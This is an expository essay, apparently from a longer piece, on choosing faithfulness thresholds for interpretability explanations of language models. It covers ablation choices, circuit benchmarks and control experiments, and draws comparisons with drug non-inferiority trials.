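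The usual faithfulness score measures what the circuit can do alone, so it doesn't give the developers that share. They need to know what the model still does without the circuit, when backup components may take over. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the same distinction for explanations that pick out the important words in an input. *Sufficiency* measures how far the model's confidence in its answer drops when only those words remain, and *comprehensiveness* measures how far it drops when only those words are removed. The paper shows that these measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders. The intended use therefore determines which gap to measure as well as how large it may be.

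Developers can also test the edited model directly. If the circuit was incomplete, they will usually find out when the edit fails. They need a separate limit for side effects, such as a maximum rise in loss on ordinary text.

When an explanation is used to **certify that a behaviour is absent**, no later experiment corrects a mistake, because the explanation itself is the evidence. Suppose a customer wants assurance that a model never plants security flaws in the code it writes. As with the machinery for deception, leaving out a sufficiently rare behaviour barely changes the average gap, so an explanation could pass while omitting the behaviour the customer asked about. If the test inputs never trigger the behaviour, leaving it out adds nothing to the gap, and even the strictest limit on the gap would not reveal the omission.

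A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could give such an assurance in full. To answer a question about a model perfectly, one would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. A more limited assurance might be able to rule out behaviours above a stated size and frequency on a stated range of inputs.

### Trading faithfulness for simplicity

EMA accepts that a modest loss of efficacy can be worthwhile if the company has demonstrated that the new drug has another advantage, such as being safer or easier to take than the old one. When planning the trial, the company cannot use an advantage it merely expects to justify a wider margin. If the two drugs have different strengths, EMA advises showing first that the new drug works at all, and then that it beats the old one on the other outcome, such as safety.

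By this standard, a researcher who defends a less faithful circuit because it is smaller, and so presumably easier to understand, has to test whether people do understand it better. Suppose one circuit has 400 components and a faithfulness score of 0.95, and another has 20 components and a score of 0.85. Analysts use each circuit to predict how the full model will respond to a change in its input, and they are right 60% of the time with the large circuit and 75% with the small one. The small circuit is better for that purpose, despite its lower score. If the analysts had done equally well with both, the small circuit's simplicity would not have justified its lower score.

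The comparison with drugs is limited, because a drug that is awkward to take still treats the disease, but an explanation that nobody can follow does not explain. A complete ban on trading faithfulness for simplicity would therefore make no sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls faithfulness the "non-negotiable" requirement but also notes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand. Those two statements are compatible only if "faithful" already allows for some gap. Parker expects scientists will sometimes prefer less accurate models even when computing power is plentiful, because human cognitive limits will remain.

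EMA's order of decisions does carry over to circuits. The researcher first decides how large a gap the intended use allows, then looks for the simplest explanation within it. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) follows a similar order, taken from earlier work by Ribeiro. Candidates must first approximate the model well, and the simple ones among those count as explanations. But a candidate meets the first requirement if its error is close to the lowest among the candidates, so when they all approximate the model poorly, even the best may be too far from it for the intended use.

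Simplification can also remove what the user wanted to know. *Faithful to What?* (2025) approximated neural networks with linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs. In several cases the linear model closely matched the network's outputs but predicted the data less well than the network did, and sometimes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. Someone who wanted a rough forecast of the network's outputs could accept that gap, but it would be too large for someone who wanted to know why the network predicts so well, because the answer lies in the part the linear model leaves out.

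### When nobody knows the use

Researchers often publish an explanation without knowing what others will do with it. Wallis (2026) raises this problem for scientific data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. Wallis is criticizing Bokulich and Parker (2021), who hold in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* that people should evaluate data by their fitness for particular purposes. Wallis uses an example from microbiome research to argue that this can fail when the people who generate the data are not the people who use them.

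The IOI circuit is a similar case, because researchers later adopted it as a benchmark. A gap of 13% may be harmless in a demonstration that people can understand such a behaviour at all. It matters more when researchers use the circuit to score automatic circuit-finding methods, because a method will score lower for finding a relevant head that the circuit omits.

Authors can reply by stating which uses their gap is small enough for. Parker allows evaluators to measure a model's accuracy first and work out later which purposes it serves. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such a statement in its definition of faithfulness, under which an explanation is faithful only with respect to a named family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and must predict the effects of those interventions to within $\xi$. For the IOI circuit, the authors might say that a 13%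 gap is small enough for the explanation to guide further experiments on the 26 heads but too large to rule out a role for other heads.

Even when the intended use of an explanation is known, some choices about it may remain open. US lenders who refuse someone credit must state the principal reasons, so the law fixes the explanation's purpose and much of its form. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved.

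## The view that there should be no threshold

Some researchers would set no threshold. They would always report how faithful an explanation is and let each reader decide whether that is enough, which authors can do even when they don't know how others will use the explanation. These researchers regard faithfulness as a matter of degree and object that a pass mark discards information. With a pass mark of 0.85, circuits that score 0.86 and 0.99 both pass, and circuits that score 0.84 and 0.10 both fail.

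### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which predates most research on circuits in language models, that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. They reviewed ways of explaining language-processing models, such as heat maps that mark the important words in an input. Researchers mostly treated these methods as either faithful or unfaithful. They would construct a case in which a method gave a misleading explanation and conclude that the method was unfaithful.

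Jacovi and Goldberg thought testing whether explanations are strictly faithful was unproductive because any method will fail. An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so the two will diverge on some inputs. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. These could be measured by model and task, since a method might work well for film reviews and badly for question answering. They could also be measured by region of the input space, since a method that is unreliable in general may still be reliable for a group of similar inputs.

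They also warned against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how well people perform with it. In their imaginary example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking explanations more, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

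But Jacovi and Goldberg still asked for a measure that would let researchers say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice, which requires a cutoff on the scale.

### How MIB avoids a cutoff

Methods for finding circuits usually give each edge an importance score, and the researcher keeps the edges above some threshold. A lower threshold gives a larger and usually more faithful circuit. Mueller and colleagues didn't want this choice to affect comparisons between methods, so MIB tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, which MIB summarises with two measures:

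$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, and $f$ is its faithfulness score. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against $k$, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best.

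A method does well on CPR if it finds components that help the model do the task, and on CMD if its circuits behave like the model, including its mistakes. Suppose one method's circuits score 0.9 at nearly every size and another's score 1.3. The second method has the better CPR (1.3 against 0.9), but the first has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.3).

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) shows this difference in the results of a competition that used MIB. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a method that averages the scores of several others had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. A method that filters out edges with inconsistent effects had a lower CPR, 1.89, but a slightly better CMD, 0.02. For each method, the two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because a curve that stays within 0.03 of 1 on average has an area under it between 0.97 and 1.03.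 The circuits behind the CPR of 2.43 are presumably made up mostly of components that favour the right answer.

Neither measure determines whether a particular circuit is good enough. Mueller and colleagues say their approach is mainly useful for relative comparisons, and they could not work out the best or worst score a method could get on a realistic network. The random circuits they scored had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. A method gets 0.75 if its circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the edges, because MIB then interpolates linearly from 0 at half the edges to 1 at the full model.

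Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise both of MIB's measures for giving too little weight to small circuits. Sizes from 1% to 2% of the model count as much as sizes from 50% to 51%, where almost any method has already recovered the behaviour. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges are the ones a person might be able to understand, but they make up only 1% of the total. In one of their examples, on subject-verb agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking of components recovers the behaviour early, while another recovers it late and then overshoots. The late ranking does better on both of MIB's measures. The early one does better on their own score, which takes the area on a logarithmic axis, so that going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

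### The experiment with adversarial training

Adam Elimadi's experiment in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* is good evidence that a single threshold can mislead. He tested whether a model whose activations are easier to decompose also has smaller circuits. He further trained two copies of the published GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy had standard training. For the other, half of the training loss came from inputs perturbed by a ten-step search, which shifted the vectors representing the tokens in whatever direction most increased the loss, by up to 10% of the vectors' average length.

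The adversarially trained copy became much harder to disrupt. The same kind of attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard copy. Both copies still preferred the right name in more than 99% of IOI sentences, so any difference in circuit size was not due to one being worse at the task. The adversarially trained copy's activations were also easier to decompose. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed them with slightly less error, and fewer of its features were active on the task (1,196 compared with 1,612).

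Elimadi then ranked all 32,491 edges in each copy by their estimated importance for IOI. He kept the top-ranked edges, gave every other edge its value from a sentence with the two names swapped, and measured faithfulness on 200 sentences. He repeated this for 16 circuit sizes, each roughly double the last, and recorded the first size that reached each threshold.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard training | Edges, adversarial training |
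|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which copy seems to have the smaller circuit depends on the threshold. The ties at 80% and 85% are partly due to the spacing of the circuit sizes tested, because a count of 1,000 means only that 512 edges were too few.

The scores at each size show what happened:

| Edges kept | Score, standard training | Score, adversarial training |
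|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard copy quickly reaches 0.87 and then gains only 0.04 from the next 7,000 edges. On that flat stretch, a small change in the threshold greatly changes the circuit's size. At 86% the standard copy needs 1,000 edges, and at 92% it needs 16,000. The adversarially trained copy reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but falls back to 0.92 with 4,000, so it passes a 95% threshold and then fails it with a larger circuit. Reporting a single edge count would leave out both facts.

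The adversarially trained models' advantage at high thresholds is more reliable than the standard copy's advantage at 70%. The high-threshold advantage held for all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks, and again when he trained a new pair on different text. In that new pair, the adversarially trained model needed fewer edges at 70% too (512 against 1,000).

### The area can mislead too

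The area under the whole curve may not be a fair replacement for a single threshold. Elimadi calculated it on a logarithmic axis and got 0.87 for the standard copy and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, out of a maximum of about 10.4. The standard copy does better by this measure, although it needs four times as many edges at 90% and eight times as many at 95%.

Its lead comes entirely from circuits with at most 512 edges, none of which scores above 0.73. Among larger circuits, the adversarially trained copy has the larger area. Circuits with 32 edges or fewer take up a third of the logarithmic axis, and all those he tested in both copies score below 0, which is worse than the ablated baseline. It is hard to see why differences between such poor circuits should help decide which model is simpler to explain.

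On a linear axis, which MIB uses, the same scores give areas of about 0.94 for the standard copy and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one, which reverses their order. About half of the weight on this axis goes to circuits with more than 16,000 edges, which nobody could read. Using the area therefore replaces the choice of threshold with a choice of axis, which is harder to notice. Elimadi uses the area only to describe partial recovery and doesn't count a circuit below 85% as faithful, so he too relies on a threshold to decide which part of the curve matters.

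*Query Circuits* (2025) suggests a way to avoid using the area. It turns each circuit's distance from the model's performance into a score and compares methods along the whole trade-off between size and faithfulness. A method that is better at every size is better whatever the axis, but if the curves cross, as in Elimadi's experiment, which method is better depends on the size or score the reader cares about.

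### Choosing a level of precision

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on interpretability, has a more basic objection to asking whether an explanation is faithful. In *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), he argues that we can interpret a neural network only at a given level of precision.

Word statistics are at the coarse end of the range. A table of which tokens tend to follow the previous two or three accounts for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large language model, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of the large model. At the fine end, an explanation that matched the network exactly would have to cover every accident of training. These accidents arise because the training data are noisy and only a sample of the possible data, training involves random choices, and a network can only approximate many of the functions it learns.

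Vaintrob considers some natural stopping points between these extremes. An explanation of everything that lowers the training loss would have to include the individual examples that networks memorise with spare capacity, since each one lowers the loss a little. Explaining only what lowers the loss on new text would exclude most of this memorisation. It would still include, for example, a passage of obscure fan fiction that fans have posted dozens of times, so it appears in both the training and test data. He concludes that there is no sharp line between memorisation and generalisation, and that an explanation should aim at a stated point between them.

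To find that point, he proposes making the model worse in a controlled way:

1. Choose a loss somewhat higher than the model's.
2. Search near the model's weights for a random setting that has this loss. An existing algorithm, Langevin sampling, does this by alternating training steps with added noise.
3. Test the explanation on the degraded model.

The noise should first destroy whatever takes a lot of information to store but does little to reduce the loss, such as memorised examples. General mechanisms should last longer. Vaintrob prefers adding noise to using an earlier training checkpoint, because models often learn less general behaviour first and generalise later.

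The method could help with the problem that ablation and similar interventions themselves damage the model. Suppose an experiment replaces some activations to test a claim about late layers, and the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1. If a model degraded to a loss of 2.1 behaves the same way as the altered one, Vaintrob would take that as strong evidence that the claim is correct at that level of precision, even though it isn't exactly true of the original model.

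He also suggests degrading a model by about as much as it falls short of the best model available. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and a much stronger one has 1.9, a mechanism that survives degradation to 2.1 counts as general, and one that disappears counts as mostly memorised. Greenblatt and Shlegeris chose their margin by comparing GPT-4 with its weaker predecessor, while Vaintrob compares a model with a stronger successor. His margin therefore grows whenever someone trains a better model, and mechanisms that once counted as general may then count as memorised, although the older model has not changed.

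Vaintrob presents this as a proposal and suggests experiments to test it. He expects the sampling to take more compute than fine-tuning a model but less than retraining it. He is unsure that loss is the best measure of precision, partly because some models can lower their loss just by scaling up their largest logits, and he thinks better measures probably exist. A reader of the post objected that some abilities, perhaps including learning from examples in the prompt, may appear only once a model is good enough, so degrading the model could remove a general mechanism all at once. Vaintrob accepts that a narrow study like the one of IOI can use the trained model. The level of precision matters when someone claims to have explained a behaviour fully.

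### Why decisions still need a cutoff

With a curve, an auditor still has to decide whether to rely on an explanation, and a researcher who wants to label the parts of a circuit still has to pick one circuit. If the authors set no threshold, the people who act on their results will set their own, perhaps without noticing.

Drug regulators have met the same reluctance to say how many extra deaths would be acceptable when a treatment prevents deaths. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005), which the agency's 2025 draft is meant to replace, argues that refusing every margin also carries a risk. If a trial finds no clear difference, the new drug may be worse than the old one or better, so doctors who stay with the old drug risk using the inferior one.

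For such cases the guideline suggests testing whether the new drug is better, but with a less strict standard of proof than usual. It acknowledges that this involves an implicit margin. In its example, the lower end of the confidence interval for the new drug's advantage is 0 at the 85% level and −5 at the 95% level. Accepting the drug on the 85% interval is the same as accepting it on the 95% interval with a margin of 5. The area under a faithfulness curve also involves an implicit judgement.

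The guideline requires no margin to show that a drug works at all if the trial includes a placebo group. Circuit researchers can always run the ablated baseline, so they likewise need no threshold to claim that a circuit recovers some of a behaviour, but they do need one to claim that the part it misses doesn't matter.

In its 2025 draft, EMA warns against just publishing the confidence interval and letting readers conclude whatever it supports. Reading a conclusion off the observed interval amounts to testing a series of ever smaller margins and stopping just before the test fails, so the margin comes from the data. EMA says this can raise the rate of false positives if the trial also formally tests secondary outcomes, and it wants any such series of tests planned beforehand.

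The warning applies when there are many results to choose from. It doesn't undermine Koobs and Koning's proposal to report an upper limit on a single difference, because that limit holds whatever gap the reader can accept. With 16 circuit sizes and a 2.5% chance at each that the interval makes the circuit look better than it is, the chance of at least one such error is 33% if the errors are independent. The real figure is probably lower, since all 16 circuits run on the same sentences. But a reader who picks the best-looking point on the curve is more likely than usual to pick one with this error.

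EMA doesn't rely on its margins alone, either. When a drug passes, the agency still assesses the drug's overall benefits and risks, including weaknesses in how the company ran the trial.

### What to report instead of a verdict

Under the 2005 guideline, investigators should not conclude merely that a trial has shown "non-inferiority", but should make a more precise statement that reflects the trial's aims. A circuit paper could likewise replace "the circuit is faithful" with the numbers. For the standard copy in Elimadi's experiment, the statement might be that the top 1,000 of 32,491 edges recover 87% of the difference between the ablated baseline and the model, the top 8,000 recover 91%, and the top 16,000 recover 98%.

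To interpret the percentages in such a statement, readers need the scores of the full model and the ablated baseline in their original units, the kind of ablation, and the method used to rank the components. Researchers should report the circuit's scores at every size tested, including any that fall below 0, rise above 1 or drop as the circuit grows. Random circuits of the same sizes would show how much of the recovery comes from size alone.

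Each score also needs a confidence interval. Some readers will choose a point after seeing the curve, so the researcher can widen the intervals until, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true scores. For 16 sizes, a 99.7% interval for each is wide enough. The researcher can instead choose a circuit using one set of sentences and measure it again on another.

A second curve should show what the model loses when researchers ablate only the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this measure "kill". They also run the same ablation on other tasks, because a circuit whose parts the model uses for everything would score well on "kill" without being specific to the behaviour. Researchers who still want to summarise a curve with a single number should say which axis they used and whether the other axis would change the ranking.

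## Whether the test can tell a good explanation from a bad one

A small performance gap between a circuit and the full model is evidence for the circuit only if a bad circuit would have left a larger gap. Drug regulators ask the same question of non-inferiority trials when they ask whether a trial had assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Circuit researchers can check whether their tests make such distinctions much more easily than doctors can. Where they have checked, good and bad explanations scored nearly the same on some tests.

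### Why a careless trial favours the new drug

Suppose an established drug beats a placebo by 10 points, a new drug has no effect, and the margin is 4 points. In a well-run trial, the new drug falls short of the established one by about 10 points and fails. Now suppose that 70% of the patients in both groups stop taking their pills in the first week. The established drug can help only the other 30%, so its average benefit drops to 3 points. The new drug now falls short by only 3 points, and in a large trial the confidence interval might run from 2.2 to 3.8. That whole interval is below the margin, so the new drug passes even though it has no effect.

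Wrong diagnoses and imprecise measurements also make the two groups look alike. This makes it harder to show that a drug beats a placebo, so a company trying to show that has a reason to run the trial well. In a non-inferiority trial, the same errors help the company. The results don't reveal the problem, because when two groups have similar outcomes, both may have benefited or neither may have.

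Regulators prefer to solve this by adding a third group of patients who take a placebo. Analysts first compare the established drug with the placebo. In the example, they would find a difference of 3 points where earlier trials had found 10, and would know that a margin of 4 no longer rules out a drug that does nothing. This check matters for antidepressants, because trials often fail to distinguish drugs known to work from a placebo. But while a placebo is acceptable for hay fever, it is unacceptable for bacterial meningitis, which usually kills untreated patients. For such illnesses, regulators have to rely on old trials and the constancy assumption.

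For circuits, the ablated baseline serves as the placebo, and researchers can add random circuits of the same size as a further control. Both take little compute, since the software that Shi and colleagues released evaluates hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

### How far the score of one circuit can move

Miller and colleagues list six choices a researcher must make when testing a circuit by ablation. The choices include how finely to divide the model, whether to run it on a normal input and destroy information or on a corrupted input and restore it, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination. They then re-tested the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%, and varied the other three choices.

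- **Nodes or edges.** Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of heads joined by particular edges, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. That leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including connections that are not in their diagram. Ablating the edges outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores.
- **Replacement value.** Activations from single sentences gave lower scores than averages did, although with edges the difference could have been chance.
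- **Token positions.** Ablating at every position in the sentence, rather than only at the positions specified for the circuit, lowered the score.

The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed uses edges at specified positions, and its median score was well over 100%. Other combinations scored below 0%.

Smaller details also affected the score. The circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary … John") than on those that mention it second, and its score rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages for mean ablation. The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one sentence and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 1.5 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 5.5 / 6, or 92%, but averaging the two percentages, 150% and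 80%, gives 115%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, while Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by averaging the percentages.

In another of their cases, the test has no sensitivity. A circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. If researchers mean-ablate the whole model, it is right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Resample ablation instead inserts activations for an athlete who plays a different sport, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Under resample ablation, the circuit and the fully ablated model both scored 0%. The people who proposed the circuit wanted only to find where the model recalls the fact and didn't expect those components to do the task alone, so this result doesn't refute them. But someone who saw only the circuit's score could not tell whether the circuit or the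 test caused it.

A fixed percentage such as 80% therefore means little without a fixed procedure. Some of the variation arises because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a model built with Tracr that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each letter. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge, but resample ablation preserves it, because the positions are the same in every input, so the edge can be left out. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, searched for it with resample ablation, and concluded that their three search methods worked imperfectly. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both steps, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

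Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences suits those who take that for granted. The claim being tested determines some of the procedure. For example, researchers who claim that particular edges matter should ablate edges. But Miller and colleagues see no clearly correct choice between mean and resample ablation.

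### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value. They distinguish two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing, and only deletion shows that a component matters. *Deletion* removes information the model needs. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, either by making the model treat the input as a different one or by creating a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

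Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies on one component to choose between two labels. If the component's information is removed, the classifier's best prediction is a probability of 50% for each label, which gives a loss of about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from an input with the other label, the classifier assigns a probability of 100% to the wrong label, and its loss is infinite.

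Optimal ablation replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Researchers start from the component's average value and adjust it by gradient descent. The result can't do more damage than zero, mean or ordinary resample ablation, because those also use values that carry no information about the current input, and the best single value does at least as well as any other value or random mixture of values.

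Most of the damage from the usual ablation methods seems to be spoofing. For a typical component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. With optimal ablation, Li and Janson's 1,000-edge circuits came 62% closer to the full model than with mean ablation and 88% closer than with resample ablation. The choice of method also affects how circuits found by hand compare with those found by search. Under the other methods, a search algorithm found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error than the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error.

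Replacement values chosen to do little damage help bad circuits as well as good ones. Li and Janson report that random circuits on IOI were 4.53 away from the full model under mean ablation and 6.53 under resample ablation, but only 2.72 under optimal ablation, measured in KL divergence (how much two sets of probabilities differ). Even so, the random circuits were much further from the model than the ones found by search. When the replacement values came from a copy of the sentence with other names in it, random circuits were 4.26 away from the model, while a circuit of only 385 edges was 0.22 away.

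Researchers who use optimal ablation still have to choose between nodes and edges. They also fit the constants to a particular set of sentences, so the constants can supply anything those sentences have in common. Finally, they have to decide what the constants should preserve. Li and Janson keep the output close to the full model's predictions, while Mueller and colleagues, who include optimal ablation as an option in MIB, minimise the error in predicting the task's text. An ablated model can do better than the original on a target like Mueller and colleagues', but not on Li and Janson's, because the original already matches its own predictions exactly.

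### Comparisons with random circuits

Besides their equivalence test, Shi and colleagues compared each published circuit with 100 random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it had a chosen number of edges. A published circuit passed if they could conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it was more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of that size. This required it to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

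They then compared the published circuits with larger random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits still outperformed random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits outperformed those with 30%. All four had failed the equivalence test, so the combined results resemble a three-arm trial in which a new drug clearly beats the placebo but clearly falls short of the established treatment.

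Outperforming random circuits that include 90% of the model's edges shows that the published circuits are better than chance, but not that they perform close to the model. If a task depends on 50 edges and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, the chance that it includes all 50 is about 0.5%. Nearly every random circuit of that size is therefore missing something the task needs.

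Shi and colleagues also reversed the test: they removed a circuit from the model and measured the damage. Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But when they increased the size of the random circuits, they found that for IOI and greater-than, even removing the entire model did less damage than removing the published circuit.

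This happened when they replaced the removed components' activations with ones from a corrupted sentence, but not when they used zero ablation. A likely reason is that a fully ablated model gives its answer for the corrupted sentence, which for IOI is roughly neutral between the two names. When only the circuit is removed, the remaining components that work against the right answer can push the output past neutral, toward the wrong name. A test of what the model needs should give its highest score to the whole model. Shi and colleagues concluded that this kind of removal test can't establish a circuit's quality by itself.

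Ordinary faithfulness scores are also bad at detecting unnecessary edges. To find such edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to each circuit, measured the effect of removing an edge from those paths, and looked for edges in the original circuit whose removal had no greater effect. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. These circuits would pass a faithfulness threshold with or without the extra edges.

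### A four-arm test of a circuit for in-context learning

A more recent experiment, in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), used a more complete set of controls. It studied how language models learn an arbitrary labelling rule from examples in the prompt. The model reads a list of sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and then labels a new sentence. Gao and Gao propose that the model stores the kind of sentence alongside each label, and that at the end of the prompt, *reader heads* look up the labels that followed similar sentences, while *brake heads* push against the most recent label.

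They measure performance by how much more probable the model makes the right label than the wrong one, on a logarithmic scale in nats. A difference of 0.69 nats means the right label is twice as probable. They kept 79 attention heads in Qwen3-4B, along with its late MLPs, and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the final position with their values from a similar prompt. They also ran the test keeping a random set of about as many heads from the same layers, and keeping no heads. Later they added 110 heads, which they had found by studying prompts whose labels are real words, and repeated the test. The scores below follow from the differences they report.

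| | Symbols such as "foo" | Rare words such as "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Circuit of 79 heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of similar size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| No heads | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Circuit of 189 heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The test clearly separates the 79-head circuit from both controls, which score about the same as each other. So the circuit contains something that a random set doesn't. The circuit scores 59% on symbols and 51% on rare words with the faithfulness formula used earlier.

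The 59% estimate is imprecise. On symbols, the circuit falls short of the model by 0.28 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.50, and the full model beats the empty circuit by 0.69 nats. If we treat the 0.69 as exact, the circuit keeps between 28% and 87% of the effect. Because that range extends below 50%, the circuit would fail a rule that required it to preserve half the effect.

Gao and Gao regard the 189-head circuit as complete, at least in the layers where they think the mechanism operates, because it does better than the full model on both kinds of label. But it is worse than the smaller circuit by a two-sided standard, which counts a gap in either direction. On symbols, the 79 heads do worse than the model by 0.28 nats, while the 189 heads do better by 0.89. The larger circuit outperforms the model because many of the heads still outside it lower the model's performance, much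 like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

The circuit does best when the labels are real words, such as "animal" and "food". Gao and Gao ran each prompt again with the two words swapped, which let them separate the part of the score that depends on the examples from the part that depends on the words' ordinary meanings. The full model scores 2.87 on the part that depends on the examples.

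| | Change from the full model |
|---|---|
| Circuit of 189 heads | −0.16 (95% interval −0.71 to 0.38) |
| Random set | −2.89 |
| No heads | −3.12 |

Here the circuit keeps almost all of the effect, while the controls lose all of it. The circuit's faithfulness score is 95%, with an interval from about 77% to 112% if we again treat the baseline as exact. Because of the interval's lower end, the circuit would narrowly fail a rule requiring it to keep 80% of the effect, which allows a loss of 0.62, but would pass at 75%, which allows 0.78. This is good evidence, but it depends on the replacement value. With averages instead of values from single prompts, the same circuit overshoots the model by 0.97.

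The test also covers only part of the explanation. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the final position, so the full model still processed the examples and stored the labels. A wrong theory of how the labels are stored would therefore also have passed. They tested label storage separately, by moving activations between pairs of prompts.

### When the controls expose a faulty test

Gao and Gao first replaced the heads' outputs with averages taken over ordinary text. On rare words, their circuit then scored −0.79, a random set of heads scored −0.83, and no heads at all scored −0.82, while the full model scored 1.13. The replacement values were so far from the heads' usual outputs that the later layers couldn't work normally, and no circuit could have done well. Anyone who saw only the circuit's score could have mistaken it for a refutation, but it was no evidence against the circuit, because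 a test that every circuit fails, or every circuit passes, can't tell a good one from a bad one.

Gao and Gao later made a mistake that was harder to see. They took replacement values from the next prompt in their list. In the test with symbols, that prompt happened to contain the same sentences in the same order, with a different pair of labels. The supposedly uninformative values therefore contained the right pattern of answers, and the 79-head circuit appeared to beat the model by 0.49 nats. After the correction, it fell short by 0.28, so the mistake had shifted the result by 0.77 nats, more than the full model's score of 0.55. In the test with real words, the next prompt had the labels swapped, so the same mistake inserted the opposite pattern and made circuits look worse.

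A test can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. In another experiment, Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer. They then copied what later positions can read from the label positions, at every layer, into a run on the original prompt. This reproduced the reversal exactly, a change of 7.18 nats, but does not by itself prove that the label positions hold the crucial information.

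Gao and Gao show that replacing the activations at the label positions at every layer produces the full reversal in any transformer, including one with random weights. The two prompts differ only at those positions, so after the replacement every other position has to compute what it would have computed on the exchanged prompt. This result therefore can't show that an explanation of a particular model is right. A reviewer had pointed this out to them and had checked it on random transformers. A more informative result came from copying only the part of the activations that attention heads pass on, and only in nine of the upper layers. This reproduced 86% of the reversal, which the design of a transformer doesn't guarantee.

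An untrained network is a useful control. If a method's explanations score as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one, the scores can't be evidence about anything the trained network learned.

### Random errors as a control for autoencoders

An obvious control for sparse autoencoders is a random error of the same size. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, a researcher compared each autoencoder reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation, and measured how much each changed the model's predictions over 2 million tokens. If an autoencoder lost only unimportant detail, its errors should do no more harm than random ones.

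In the residual stream, the autoencoders' errors changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors did. The ratio stayed above 2 when the researcher replaced the activation at only one token, so the cause wasn't just many small errors adding up. For autoencoders trained on the output of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

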